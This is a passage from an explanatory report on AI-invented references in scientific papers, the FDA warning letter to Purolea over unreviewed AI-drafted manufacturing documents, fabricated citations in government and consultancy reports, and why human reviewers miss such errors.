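5. Treat the unmatched rate before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 as ordinary error, and count any later excess as invented.

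Suppose 10 in every 1,000 references failed to match in 2022 and 14 did in 2025. The method would estimate that 4 in every 1,000 references in 2025 were invented, but it would not identify which ones.

The papers came from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, a free archive of published biomedical articles. The last two columns show the percentage-point rise in the share of papers with a few unmatched references and in the share with many.

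| Collection | Invented share of references, August 2025 | Invented references that month | Rise in papers with up to 10% unmatched | Rise in papers with at least half unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (physics, mathematics, computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 | 3.6 | 0.10 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 | 1.5 | 0.17 |
| SSRN (social science, law) | 1.91% | 767 | 7.4 | 2.0 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 | 1.4 | 0.02 |

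The four collections gained an estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trends through August continued to December. PubMed Central accounts for nearly two thirds of the total through August, and the team estimated its count from a 10% sample of papers.

Most of the affected papers have only a few bad references among many good ones, so a handful of careless authors can't account for the rise. SSRN is a partial exception, since the share of papers there with at least half their references unmatched has risen by about two percentage points.

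The total could be too high, because references that became harder to match after 2022 for any other reason would be counted as invented. It could also be too low, because the method tests only whether a title exists, so a real title with invented authors passes. The method also accepts a title that several papers have cited, even if nobody can find the work, so an invented reference may count as real once enough people have copied it. The exact total is much less certain than the involvement of language models, since the sharp rise is hard to explain without them and papers with more signs of AI-written text also had more unmatched references.

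In all four collections, the steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Topaz attributes the delay to the 100 to 200 days journals take to publish a biomedical paper. That can't be the whole explanation, because preprint servers post papers much faster and show the same timing. Zhao and colleagues suggest the cause may be newer assistants that search the web and produce citations automatically. This fits poorly with the tests in which search tools nearly eliminated invented references. Perhaps more authors began to let models supply their references.

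Invented references are most common in papers by small teams and newcomers. On arXiv, senior authors whose papers contain invented references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than senior authors on comparable papers. In PubMed Central, they had published 27% fewer. Newcomers know less of the literature, so they are less likely to notice an unfamiliar title. By 2025 these senior authors had caught up with the others in output, so they now produce far more papers in which invented references can appear.

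### The *Lancet* audit and its two units

After his own mishap, Topaz led an audit of biomedical papers, which *The Lancet* published as a letter in May 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. The team examined 2.5 million open-access papers that entered PubMed Central between January 2023 and February 2026. When a reference had an identifier, their software looked up the article with that identifier and compared its title with the cited one. It filtered out harmless mismatches and searched four databases for the remaining cited titles. The team counted a reference as fabricated if none of the databases had its title.

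They found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. The letter measures the trend both by papers and by references, and the two are easy to confuse:

| Period | Papers with at least one invented reference | Invented references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | about 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 (at the end of the year) |
| 1 January to 18 February 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

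The widely reported 12-fold rise is in the number of invented references per 10,000 papers. The share of papers with at least one invented reference rose about tenfold. Affected papers averaged about 1.1 invented references in 2023 and about 1.6 in early 2026.

These figures are far lower than those of Zhao and colleagues. The audited papers averaged 39 checkable references each, so 51.3 invented references per 10,000 papers is about 1.3 per 10,000 references. Zhao's team estimated 27 per 10,000 references for the same archive, about twenty times as many.

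Much of the gap probably comes from the references that Topaz's team left out. They could check only those with an identifier, about 97 million of 126 million, and a work that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) suspects that many of the invented references in the audit had an identifier only because a publisher's software matched them to the wrong article. The same reader searched reference lists for works credited to both "J. Doe" and "J. Smith", and reported finding more than 300 suspicious papers.

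The audit's count is best treated as a minimum. Practical Neurology notes that the team estimated how many of its findings were correct (91%) but not how many invented references it missed. Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, told Retraction Watch that the letter also lacks considerable detail about its methods.

Review articles had 16.7 invented references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other papers. This is a concern because reviews feed into clinical guidelines. But reviews also have longer reference lists, so their rate per reference may be no higher.

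The audit can't show who or what invented the references. In one surgical journal, the same two people were core authors on 11 papers in 2025. These papers covered topics as different as gene editing and gut bacteria, and contained 15 invented references in total. Topaz's team considers this pattern typical of a paper mill, a business that sells manuscripts. Paper mills may also use language models, so an invented reference could come from both.

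### Audits of single fields

Smaller audits can check suspicious references by hand. *HalluCitation Matters* covers 17,842 papers from three conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025. Software flagged 2,950 papers that had at least one reference it couldn't match, and the researchers then searched for the cited works by hand. Only 295 of those papers, or 10%, had an invented reference. The number rose from 20 papers in 2024 to 275 in 2025. Most of the affected papers at the last conference, EMNLP 2025, were in its main programme or its companion volume, not in workshops or side events.

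Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, examined 113,588 references from research on teaching computing. They confirmed 30 invented ones in 14 papers, all from 2025 and 2026. At the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the largest conference in their table, the count rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. Thirteen of the 30 references were wholly invented, and the other 17 attached a real title to at least some false authors. Zhao and colleagues' method would probably have passed most of those with real titles.

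Denny's team also found that of 828 references whose authors didn't seem to match the catalogue, 229 were correct in the published PDF, and the error was in the publisher's data. In one record, for instance, the name Chesñevar had become "Ches nevar".

Naddaf and Quill took a broader sample for *Nature*, working with Grounded AI, a company that sells reference-checking software. The software ranked more than 4,000 publications from five large publishers by how suspicious their references looked, and the journalists checked the top 100 by hand. They found that 65 had at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist, 22 had genuine references, and 13 remained unclear. If the same rate, 65 in just over 4,000, held for all 7 million or so scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would be affected. The true rate in the sample is probably higher, since the journalists checked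 only the top 100, but these five publishers may not represent the rest.

| Audit | Literature | Papers with at least one invented reference |
|---|---|---|
| *The Lancet* | Open-access biomedicine, early 2026 | 0.36% |
| Naddaf and Quill | Five large publishers, 2025 | about 1.6% |
| Denny and colleagues | SIGCSE Technical Symposium, 2026 | 2.3% |
| *HalluCitation Matters* | Three language-technology conferences, 2025 | 2.6% |

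The higher rates in computing may reflect heavier use of AI, but the audits differ in method. The language-technology audit, for example, also counts a reference as invented if it resembles a real paper but has at least two key details wrong.

### Moderation, peer review and correction

Moderators screen manuscripts before arXiv posts them, but they don't systematically check reference lists. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, invented references made up 2.2% of the references in these manuscripts, more than four times the rate in accepted papers. Moderators were therefore rejecting many of the worst manuscripts, probably for other faults. But accepted papers far outnumber rejected ones, and the team estimates that 78.8% of the invented references in manuscripts sent to arXiv were still posted there.

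Many preprints next go through journal review. The team compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still in place. This comparison leaves out papers that no journal published, including any that editors rejected because of their references. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 for this reason. Grounded AI's chief executive, who has a commercial interest in the claim, said that the company's software flags about ten times as many problems in submissions as in published papers. If he is right, publishers catch more invented references than the preprint comparison could detect.

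Publishers rarely correct these papers after publication. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers when the *Lancet* team audited them in February. Judging by the yearly rates, most of those papers had appeared since the start of 2025, and in many cases the publisher may not have known about the fake references, so the figure gives little indication of what publishers do once they are told.

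Multiplying the three percentages would not give the chance that an invented reference passes all three stages, because the percentages come from different collections, and the first two are percentages of references while the last is a percentage of papers.

### How invented works settle in Google Scholar

Google Scholar lists some works that it has found only in other papers' reference lists. This is useful for an old book that nobody has put online, but an invented work can get an entry in the same way. Suppose a paper cites the imaginary 2019 study of tamoravine by Harlow and colleagues, and Google Scholar creates an entry for it. A second author, checking whether the study exists, searches for the title, finds the entry and copies the reference. Two papers now cite the study, and a third author has more reason to trust it.

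Zhao and colleagues found that reference-list entries that lead to no real publication have become much more common since 2024 in all four collections. The second author in the example may never have used a language model. *HalluCitation Matters* gives this as a reason not to penalise authors automatically, since they may have taken an invented reference from Google Scholar or reference-management software.

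An entry in Google Scholar is therefore weak evidence that a work exists. A checker has to find the work itself, or at least the journal's page for it. According to Topaz, other papers already cite some of the invented works his team found, and some appear in systematic reviews. Companies also train models on open-access papers, so a later model could learn an invented reference as if it were real.

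### Should journals retract or correct?

The right remedy depends on how the paper uses the reference. A systematic review uses the studies it includes as its data, so if those studies don't exist, its conclusions have no basis. In September 2026 the journal *Cureus* retracted a systematic review of small language models in health care by Zain Khalpey and two colleagues, after a reader raised concerns. According to the retraction notice, 25 of the 35 included studies had the label "[Placeholder]" in the review's tables and matched no identifiable publication. The descriptions of several of the other ten did not match the works cited.

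The authors could not identify the 25 studies and accepted the journal's findings, but they proposed corrections and dispute the decision to retract. It is unclear from the notice whether a language model wrote the entries. Retraction seems right either way, because removing the placeholders would leave at most ten studies, some of them misdescribed, and the authors would have to redo the review.

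Other papers are harder to judge. Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025) describes an article that criticised websites where readers comment on published research. Five of the article's 17 references apparently don't exist, and one of those names Ivan Oransky, Retraction Watch's cofounder, as an author. In another case, someone asked a librarian to find some recent articles cited in a paper on mental health after bowel surgery. The journal issues contained different articles, and she found that 12 of the paper's 14 references did not exist. The author told Retraction Watch that she had submitted the references in error. She sent a replacement list with more nonexistent works, then a third list with real ones.

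If an author based the text on works that don't exist and then supplies a replacement reference list, someone still has to check whether the new references support the text's claims.

Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, argued alongside the *Lancet* letter that journals should retract any paper with an invented reference. Authors are responsible for the whole paper, and the threat of retraction might make them check their references. Retraction Watch reports that Topaz prefers a correction when one or two invented references are incidental to the findings. Many of the affected papers in his audit may fit this description, since 91% had only one or two.

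His own commentary supports his position. A single invented reference can get past a careful author, so we can infer little from it about the rest of the paper. But in his audit, 18 of the 30 references in an article on urinary surgery were invented, and an author who had looked up even a few of them would have noticed.

David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini, who study research ethics, argue that inventing a reference can amount to fabricating data, a form of misconduct, when the reference serves as data, as in a review. The publisher PLOS doesn't automatically classify invented references as misconduct, because misconduct requires intent, which the author's institution has to judge.

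### What happens to the authors

The best-known penalty is arXiv's. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chaired its computer science section, announced that authors would be banned for a year if a submission contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they hadn't checked a model's output. The examples that 404 Media quotes include invented references and a note from the model to "fill it in with the real numbers". After the ban, arXiv would take their papers only once a peer-reviewed journal or conference had accepted them. Tay points out that Dietterich posted this on the social network X, not on a formal arXiv page.

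In practice the rule seems somewhat milder. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that authors can ask for reinstatement after the one-year suspension. Only some must then submit peer-reviewed work, typically three papers, before the restriction ends. Co-authors usually share the penalty, but not if someone added their names without consent. For a collaboration of thousands, arXiv leaves the main sanction to the collaboration.

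Journals and conferences have their own rules, which Naddaf and Quill and Denny and colleagues describe:

| Organisation | Response to an invented reference |
|---|---|
| Springer Nature | Withdraws the submission |
| Sage, Taylor & Francis | May reject the manuscript, or ask for a revision if the conclusions are unaffected |
| Wiley | May ask the author to clarify minor problems |
| *Review of International Political Economy* | Rejects the work and does not let the authors resubmit it |
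| ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference | Rejected every submission in which it confirmed one |
| ACM, a publisher in computing | May retract a published paper over integrity problems caused by AI |
| *ACM Transactions on Computing Education* | May reject the submission without review |

The same mistake can therefore lead to a query at one publisher and a rejection at another. It can also have consequences outside the journal. Zhao and colleagues cite a news report that a professor at the University of Hong Kong stepped down as associate dean in December 2025 after a scandal over AI-generated references.

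A penalty deters authors only if they expect someone to find the invented reference. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* reports doubts that arXiv can find them. Its moderators are volunteers, and monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, according to Gault (2026). In October arXiv limited each author to two new submissions a month, which restrains the most prolific authors but doesn't limit how many people submit. arXiv still received 42,000 papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

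## How do unreviewed claims enter regulated work and official reports?

Anyone can look up the references in a published paper, but a drug factory keeps its procedures in its own files, so a mistake in them can go unnoticed until an inspector arrives.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, in October 2025. The firm told investigators that it had used AI agents to write drug specifications, procedures and production records that would comply with FDA rules. FDA's warning letter of 2 April, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), cites the firm for failing to review what the agents wrote.

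A specification lists the tests a drug must pass and the results that count as a pass. A master production record gives the ingredients and steps for making each batch, so a mistake in it can affect every batch.

### The requirement that nobody mentioned

The investigators found that Purolea had sold its drugs without process validation, which means showing that a manufacturing process reliably makes a product that meets its specification. When they pointed this out, the owner said she hadn't known about the requirement because it had never appeared in the AI agent's output.

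Suppose the procedure for making tamoravine tablets tells operators to mix the powder for ten minutes. A reviewer can compare that number with the approved recipe, but can't tell from the instruction whether anyone has established that ten minutes spreads the drug evenly through the powder. Establishing this is part of validation, which would have been missing even if every sentence in Purolea's procedures had been accurate. This report classifies that problem as a missing requirement.

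There is also an implied false claim. Purolea had the documents written to comply with FDA's requirements, but its manufacturing did not comply. The letter doesn't identify any false sentence in the documents, and FDA faulted the firm for not checking whether they were accurate. Kalie Richardson, a lawyer interviewed in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), went further than the letter and called the AI's work "completely inaccurate".

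FDA removed what seems to be the agent's name from the public version of the letter and did not publish the prompts. The owner may have asked for a list of legal requirements and received an incomplete one, or she may never have asked. Her exact words are also unknown because the letter only paraphrases her reply, although Hubmayr's *What You're Not Told by AI* prints it as a direct quotation.

### What the quality unit has to do

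American rules require every drug manufacturer to have a quality control unit, usually called the quality unit. *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit*, in eCFR's continuously updated but unofficial online text, gives this unit authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging, labels and finished drugs. Paragraph (c), which FDA cited over the AI documents, makes the unit responsible for approving or rejecting every procedure or specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. A separate rule, eCFR's *§ 211.192 Production record review*, requires the unit to review and approve all production and control records.

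Paragraph (c) therefore requires a firm to review a procedure before using it. It doesn't mention AI, and it applies equally to a procedure that a consultant wrote or that someone copied from another factory. A firm that uses an unreviewed procedure breaks the rule even if the procedure turns out to have no errors.

FDA based the validation charge on another section, 211.100. Pharmaceutical Technology's *What FDA's AI Warning Letter Tells Us About GMP Accountability* (2026) summarises that section as requiring written procedures, approved by the quality unit, that are designed to assure a drug's identity, strength, quality and purity. FDA treats validation as part of that duty, which someone who read only the summary might not realise. A reviewer therefore needs to know how FDA applies the rule as well as how it is worded.

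This makes it doubtful that a signature alone would have helped Purolea. Richardson thinks nobody at the firm knew enough about manufacturing rules to recognise that the AI was wrong. If she is right, an employee could have read every page carefully and approved it without noticing that validation was missing.

If the firm resumes production with AI, FDA requires an authorised person from the quality unit to review and clear any output or recommendation that an agent provides for compliance work. This is broader than paragraph (c), because it covers advice as well as procedures and specifications. But it would be hard to apply to the original mistake, because when an agent's output omits validation, the reviewer has nothing on that subject to clear. FDA also advised the firm to hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation against the rules, which would be more likely to find the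 omission.

Pharmaceutical Technology suggests a routine for firms that still want AI to draft such documents:

1. Decide which tasks AI may do.
2. Collect the approved sources before drafting, such as the existing specification and the validation report.
3. Have an expert compare the draft with those sources and with how the site really works.
4. Send the draft to the quality unit for the usual approval.
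5. Keep the final document, its main sources and the evidence of the review.

The second step could have exposed Purolea's problem, because looking for the validation report would have shown that the firm had none. The step works only if somebody knows the report belongs on the list. One of the article's two authors runs a vendor in this field, but most of the routine is ordinary document control.

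### How much of the case was about AI?

Three paragraphs of the long letter concern AI. The investigators also saw insects, filth and leaves in several parts of the building, and a loading door that opened the manufacturing area directly to the outdoors. Purolea released finished products without testing them for microbes. It relied on its suppliers' certificates without establishing that they were reliable, and it didn't adequately test high-risk ingredients for a type of contamination that has killed people elsewhere. Its quality unit didn't ensure that anyone reviewed batch records before release. FDA also classified the shingles and herpes products as unapproved new drugs.

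The case is good evidence that people will rely on an AI agent for legal requirements they don't know, but weak evidence that AI made this factory less safe. The agent didn't cause the insect problem, and a firm with this many basic failings probably wouldn't have had sound procedures even if a person had written them. FDA reported no injuries in its letter. Purolea had stopped production by the time FDA sent it, though some of its products were still on the market and within their expiry dates.

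Purolea's warning letter was the fourth from FDA to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI*, and the first in which FDA objected to how a drug manufacturer had used it. The earlier letters dealt with whether an AI system was itself a medical device that FDA should regulate, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026). Hubmayr's "first-ever" is consistent with this count because it refers only to letters about manufacturing practice.

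The compliance consultant Asa Waldstein told NutraIngredients that AI is helpful for strategy, such as explaining what a quality document should contain and why. Purolea relied on AI for something close to this. Waldstein also said that staff should be able to defend the contents themselves, which is the more useful advice in Purolea's case.

### Who is responsible under the newer rules?

Regulators have been writing guidance specifically for AI, but the 211 rules are still the only binding ones here.

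| Rule or guidance | Status | What it asks of people |
|---|---|---|
| 21 CFR 211.22(c) | In force | The quality unit approves or rejects procedures and specifications |
| FDA guidance on AI in regulatory decisions | Non-binding draft, published January 2025 | The company gathers evidence that the model suits its task, and the quality unit stays responsible for the finished drug |
| European Annex 22 | Draft, still under revision on 4 November 2026 | Qualified staff answer for what a language model produces, and may use one only in non-critical work |
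| Joint FDA and EMA principles | Published January 2026 | Oversight, expertise and documentation, with no named role |

FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers AI that produces information for decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. A company first defines the question and the model's role in answering it. It then estimates the risk, plans tests in proportion to that risk, runs them, records the results and decides whether the model is good enough.

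The risk depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. In one of FDA's examples, a camera system with AI checks how full every vial of an injectable drug is. A wrong volume could cause medication errors, so the consequence is high. But staff also measure a sample of vials from each batch, which makes the model's influence low and the overall risk medium. In another example, a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug that may cause a life-threatening reaction. The risk is high because both factors are high.

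By the same reasoning, Purolea's use of AI would probably count as high risk. An error in a specification can reach patients, and no one reviewed the agent's draft before it went to the factory. Competent review would have reduced the model's influence, much as sampling the vials does.

However, it isn't clear that the guidance applies to such documents. FDA excludes AI used for internal efficiency, including drafting a submission to the agency, as long as this doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study. A specification can affect quality, which suggests that it is in scope, but Pharmaceutical Technology says that this is not guidance on manufacturing documents. A search for newer versions needs to include both "AI" and "super intelligence", because FDA (2026) has used the second term for AI on its website since November 2026, under an executive order.

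The European draft, *Annex 22*, is stricter. The European Commission and PIC/S, an international body of drug inspectorates, put it out for comment in July 2025, and it would add a chapter on AI to the rules for good manufacturing practice. It states that firms should not use language models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, because such models can give different outputs for the same input. In other work, it states that adequately qualified and trained staff should always be responsible for making sure the output is suitable.

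It is debatable whether this text allows a firm to use a language model to draft a specification. A specification affects product quality, but a firm could argue that the effect is indirect if an expert has to approve the draft.

The draft also sets rules for supervising the people who check a model's output. If a firm tests a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision with its help, the firm must describe that person's responsibility, monitor their performance as it would any other manual process, and keep records. For critical work, the person may have to review every output. These clauses cover the simpler models that the annex allows in critical work, and firms may apply them to language models in other work.

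In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari gives an example of why monitoring matters. One of his clients had a tool that read reports of manufacturing problems and proposed a risk level for each. Each proposal looked reasonable, and the quality team approved them all. The team saw only after comparing several months of results that one site never had a problem rated above medium. The tool had learned from a factory that made sterile products, whereas this site did packaging. It looked for words such as "sterile" and rated problems low or medium when it didn't find them, including some that should have been rated high.

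This is one consultant's account, without figures, but it describes a failure that an approval rule like 211.22(c) would not prevent. The reviewers did their job on every report, but the pattern was visible only across reports, and none of the approvals required anyone to compare them.

The European text may still change a good deal, and its ban on critical uses might not survive. The European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) said in February that the draft had drawn about 1,300 comments and that it expected to publish a final version by the end of the year. Some respondents wanted to allow generative AI in manufacturing. EMA held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July to hear from experts, and GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the agency is reassessing its position on language models.

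On 14 January 2026, FDA and EMA jointly released ten principles for AI that generates evidence about drugs (FDA, 2026). The principles in *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* (FDA, 2026) include oversight in proportion to risk, expertise in both the technology and its use, and records that let others trace where data came from. Another, especially relevant to Purolea, is that tests should evaluate the whole system, including how people and AI work together. But the principles don't state who must do any of this, so a company could endorse all ten and still have no one responsible for a particular document.

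### FDA's own assistant

In 2025 the FDA gave its own staff a language-model assistant called Elsa, which helps with tasks such as writing and summarising reports, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*. That July, FDA employees told CNN that Elsa had cited studies that didn't exist and misrepresented real ones. Marty Makary, then the agency's commissioner, replied that he hadn't heard those concerns and that staff didn't have to use the tool. The agency's head of AI, Jeremy Walsh, acknowledged that Elsa could hallucinate like other language models.

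The employees' accounts are credible, since models of that period often invented references when they generated them without looking up sources. But the accounts don't establish how common the problem was, or whether an invented study ever influenced a decision about a drug. The reported cases are also the less dangerous ones, because employees caught the false references.

In December 2025 FDA announced that it would expand its use of AI agents in reviews of new products, inspections and administrative work. Makary, Walsh and the acting chief information officer have all left. Tala Fakhouri, whom FDA had listed as a contact for its 2025 draft guidance, told Bilodeau that it was unclear who now leads and governs the agency's AI efforts. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said that AI remains a top priority.

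### Government and consultancy reports

Governments and consultancies publish many of their reports, so outsiders can check the references, and outsiders found the errors in the best-known cases.

In May 2025 a presidential commission chaired by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on chronic disease in children. The government did not name the people who drafted it. The news site NOTUS found that seven of the studies it cited did not exist. One was a paper on anxiety in adolescents, and the epidemiologist listed as its first author, Katherine Keyes, said she hadn't written it. NOTUS also found that the report misdescribed the results of some real studies.

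The White House blamed formatting problems. The government replaced the references in a corrected version and maintained that the substance was unchanged. Formatting can garble the title of a real paper, but it can't explain a citation to a paper that its supposed author never wrote. Reporters noticed that some of the links contained a marker left by OpenAI's software. The marker suggests somebody used ChatGPT to find sources, though it doesn't prove that ChatGPT invented those seven papers.

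The consulting firm Deloitte had two similar cases that year. Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte's Canadian branch about 1.6 million Canadian dollars for a staffing plan for the province's health service. In November a local news site, The Independent, reported that at least four of the plan's references did not exist. Deloitte said it stood by its recommendations and would correct the citations. It also said that AI had not written the report, and that staff had used AI selectively to support a small number of citations.

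That reply may be true but not reassuring. If the staff wrote a claim first and then asked a model for a reference, replacing that reference with a real one doesn't show what the claim was based on.

More such documents came to light in 2026. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Fake citations, nonexistent studies*, counts five occasions on which AI hallucinations caused trouble for governments, including one involving South Africa's AI policy. In June, Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI*, described extensive hallucinations in the accounting firm's report. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, warns in the article that invented citations are becoming more common. The company has a commercial interest in the problem, but the audits of scientific papers support this warning.

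Deloitte's Australian report is the most instructive of these cases because an expert compared the corrected version with the original. The country's employment department paid Deloitte about 440,000 Australian dollars to review the system that penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations, and published the review in 2025. Chris Rudge, a legal scholar at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that didn't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte repaid part of its fee and issued a revised version, which disclosed that the team had used an OpenAI model. The department said the findings and recommendations had not changed.

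Rudge pointed out that Deloitte had sometimes replaced a single invented reference with several real ones. He took this as a sign that the original claims had not been based on any particular source.

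## Why does human review miss these claims, and who owns the check?

Deloitte's staff and the Australian employment department both handled the jobseeker review before publication, but neither caught its invented references, and we don't know why. Human review can fail in at least four ways, which need different remedies. The table illustrates them with a hospital protocol that gives the wrong dose of tamoravine, the invented drug from earlier.

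| What went wrong | In the hospital | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had the job | The pharmacist checks that the drug is in stock, and no one compares the dose with the label | Assign the check to a named person |
| Several people each assumed another had done it | The author relies on the committee, and the committee relies on the author | Have people sign for the specific check they did, not for the whole document |
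| The reviewer lacked time, sources or expertise | The pharmacist has ten minutes and no copy of the cited paper | Supply what is missing, or give the check to someone who has it |
| The reviewer checked and still missed it | She finds "50 mg" in the paper but doesn't notice that it only records what doctors prescribed | A different kind of check |

### Unassigned and assumed checks

The best evidence on who checks references is a survey of researchers in *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which received 94 valid responses. Of the 30 respondents who answered as reviewers, 23 said they don't check references thoroughly. When asked who is mainly responsible for citation accuracy, 86 of the 94 named authors and only three named reviewers. But 39 of the 94 admitted to pasting reference data into their papers without checking it, and 13 of 75 AI users said they cite model-suggested papers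 without reading them.

Reviewers therefore seem to rely on authors. About three quarters of the respondents thought peer review was bad at catching citation errors, so the survey doesn't show that authors rely on reviewers in return. Maxim Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit, told the Indian news site ThePrint that "most people assume someone is checking", which is plausible but only his impression.

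Xu and colleagues also found a small error that spread in this way. Sixteen conference papers cite the paper on AugMix, a method for training image classifiers, under a title it never had. The wrong title may come from the "cite" button on OpenReview, a site that hosts conference papers. Authors who used the button, or copied the reference from someone who had, probably assumed the title was right.

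Checking can go unassigned within a single team too. *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group* (2026) warns that if a laboratory celebrates AI-driven productivity without assigning the checking, it may fall mostly on junior researchers and women, who already do most of the unrewarded service tasks. The paper recommends that whoever uses an AI tool verify the output themselves. Similarly, Topaz told Lin Zichen that no institution is willing to take full responsibility for cleaning up papers already in print.

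### Too little time, missing sources, too little expertise

A model can write a literature review in moments, but finding out whether it is reliable may mean reading the sources, repeating an analysis or consulting an expert. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) uses "verification debt" for the checks that people put off as a result. Even a short answer can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that everyone who wants to verify an argument has to reconstruct it, although its author structured it only once.

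Xu and colleagues' work gives a rough idea of how long it takes to check citations. Their software flagged 2,530 citations, and 16 people took about a month to review them. If they worked on nothing else for 20 days, each person reviewed about eight citations a day. At that rate, one person would need a working week for a paper with 40 references. Most papers would go faster, because these were the citations that software couldn't match, and the team checked each one twice. But the team was mainly checking whether the works existed, and checking whether each work supports the sentence that cites it would usually take longer.

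Some people skip careful checks when they are short of time. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), one scientist said of AI-written code that "the more complicated it gets, the less I read it", though complicated code is probably the code that most needs reading.

Even a reviewer with plenty of time may not have the right documents. Several drug-development specialists in *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (2026) found it hard to judge AI summaries that didn't link claims to source passages. In automated research, some faults can be seen in the working files but not in the finished paper, and journals rarely ask reviewers to look at those files. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit by Luo and colleagues in which detection accuracy for such faults rose from 53.7% with the manuscript alone to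 81.5% with the working files. The test cases were constructed, so these percentages may not carry over to real papers.

Expertise is harder to supply than documents because people may not know they lack it. At the drug manufacturer Purolea, probably nobody knew enough to notice that process validation was missing.

### People who looked and still missed the error

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. According to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians received 18 patient messages with draft replies, four of which contained errors, and could edit each draft before "sending" it. The medical information service epocrates reports that they sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts without any edits, and that 13 to 15 participants didn't adequately address the errors.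 Yet 75% of the participants found the drafts safe.

If both ranges describe individual drafts, seven to nine of the 20 doctors sent each faulty draft unchanged, and at least four more edited it but left the error in. A hospital that treats edits as evidence of review would not detect the second group's missed errors.

This was a simulation, and doctors may be more careful with real patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in live pilots doctors seldom used the drafts, and that the drafts nearly always needed editing. But correcting a draft may take longer than writing the reply from scratch, according to researchers quoted in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), who analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors.

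Biro's result may reflect automation bias, the tendency to check a machine's output less carefully than a person's, but doctors might also miss errors in a colleague's draft, and the study doesn't seem to have included drafts by colleagues. Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) instead compares AI-trained physicians who receive erroneous AI advice on a diagnosis with others who receive error-free advice. Using the advice is voluntary. This design can isolate the harm done by wrong advice, but it can't show whether the same advice from a colleague would do as much harm. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, has 72 physicians assess six written cases and tests a nudge meant to make them match their scrutiny to the accuracy of the advice.

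Experiments like these show how many errors people miss but less about how they miss them. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academics, mostly PhD students, use chatbots for their own research while thinking aloud. The participants didn't know the study was about checking. Six put off checking until they needed the information for their work, and Visani Scozzi and colleagues note that this moment may never come. When participants asked for a summary of a paper, they often checked it if they knew the paper and accepted it if they didn't.

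One researcher checked a chatbot's quotation from a paper. She found its two halves in separate sentences of the same paragraph and judged it correct, although a quotation that joins two separate sentences isn't accurate. The check gave her confidence in the chatbot, and she didn't check the next two quotations. Another researcher wanted to exclude systematic reviews and rejected a paper that a search tool had wrongly labelled as one. Nobody who reads his finished work could notice this error, because the paper won't be in it.

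Six of the 16 participants noticed errors and accepted them anyway. This doesn't fit any of the four failures in the table, and it isn't always careless. One saw that a summary had named the wrong version of a model, but the difference didn't matter for her purpose. It would matter if someone else later relied on the summary.

The study had only 16 participants, too few to show how common any of this is, and most of them used models that are now old. Some researchers check a great deal. In another think-aloud study, *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026), eight of the 15 participants resorted to repeating the tool's work by hand.

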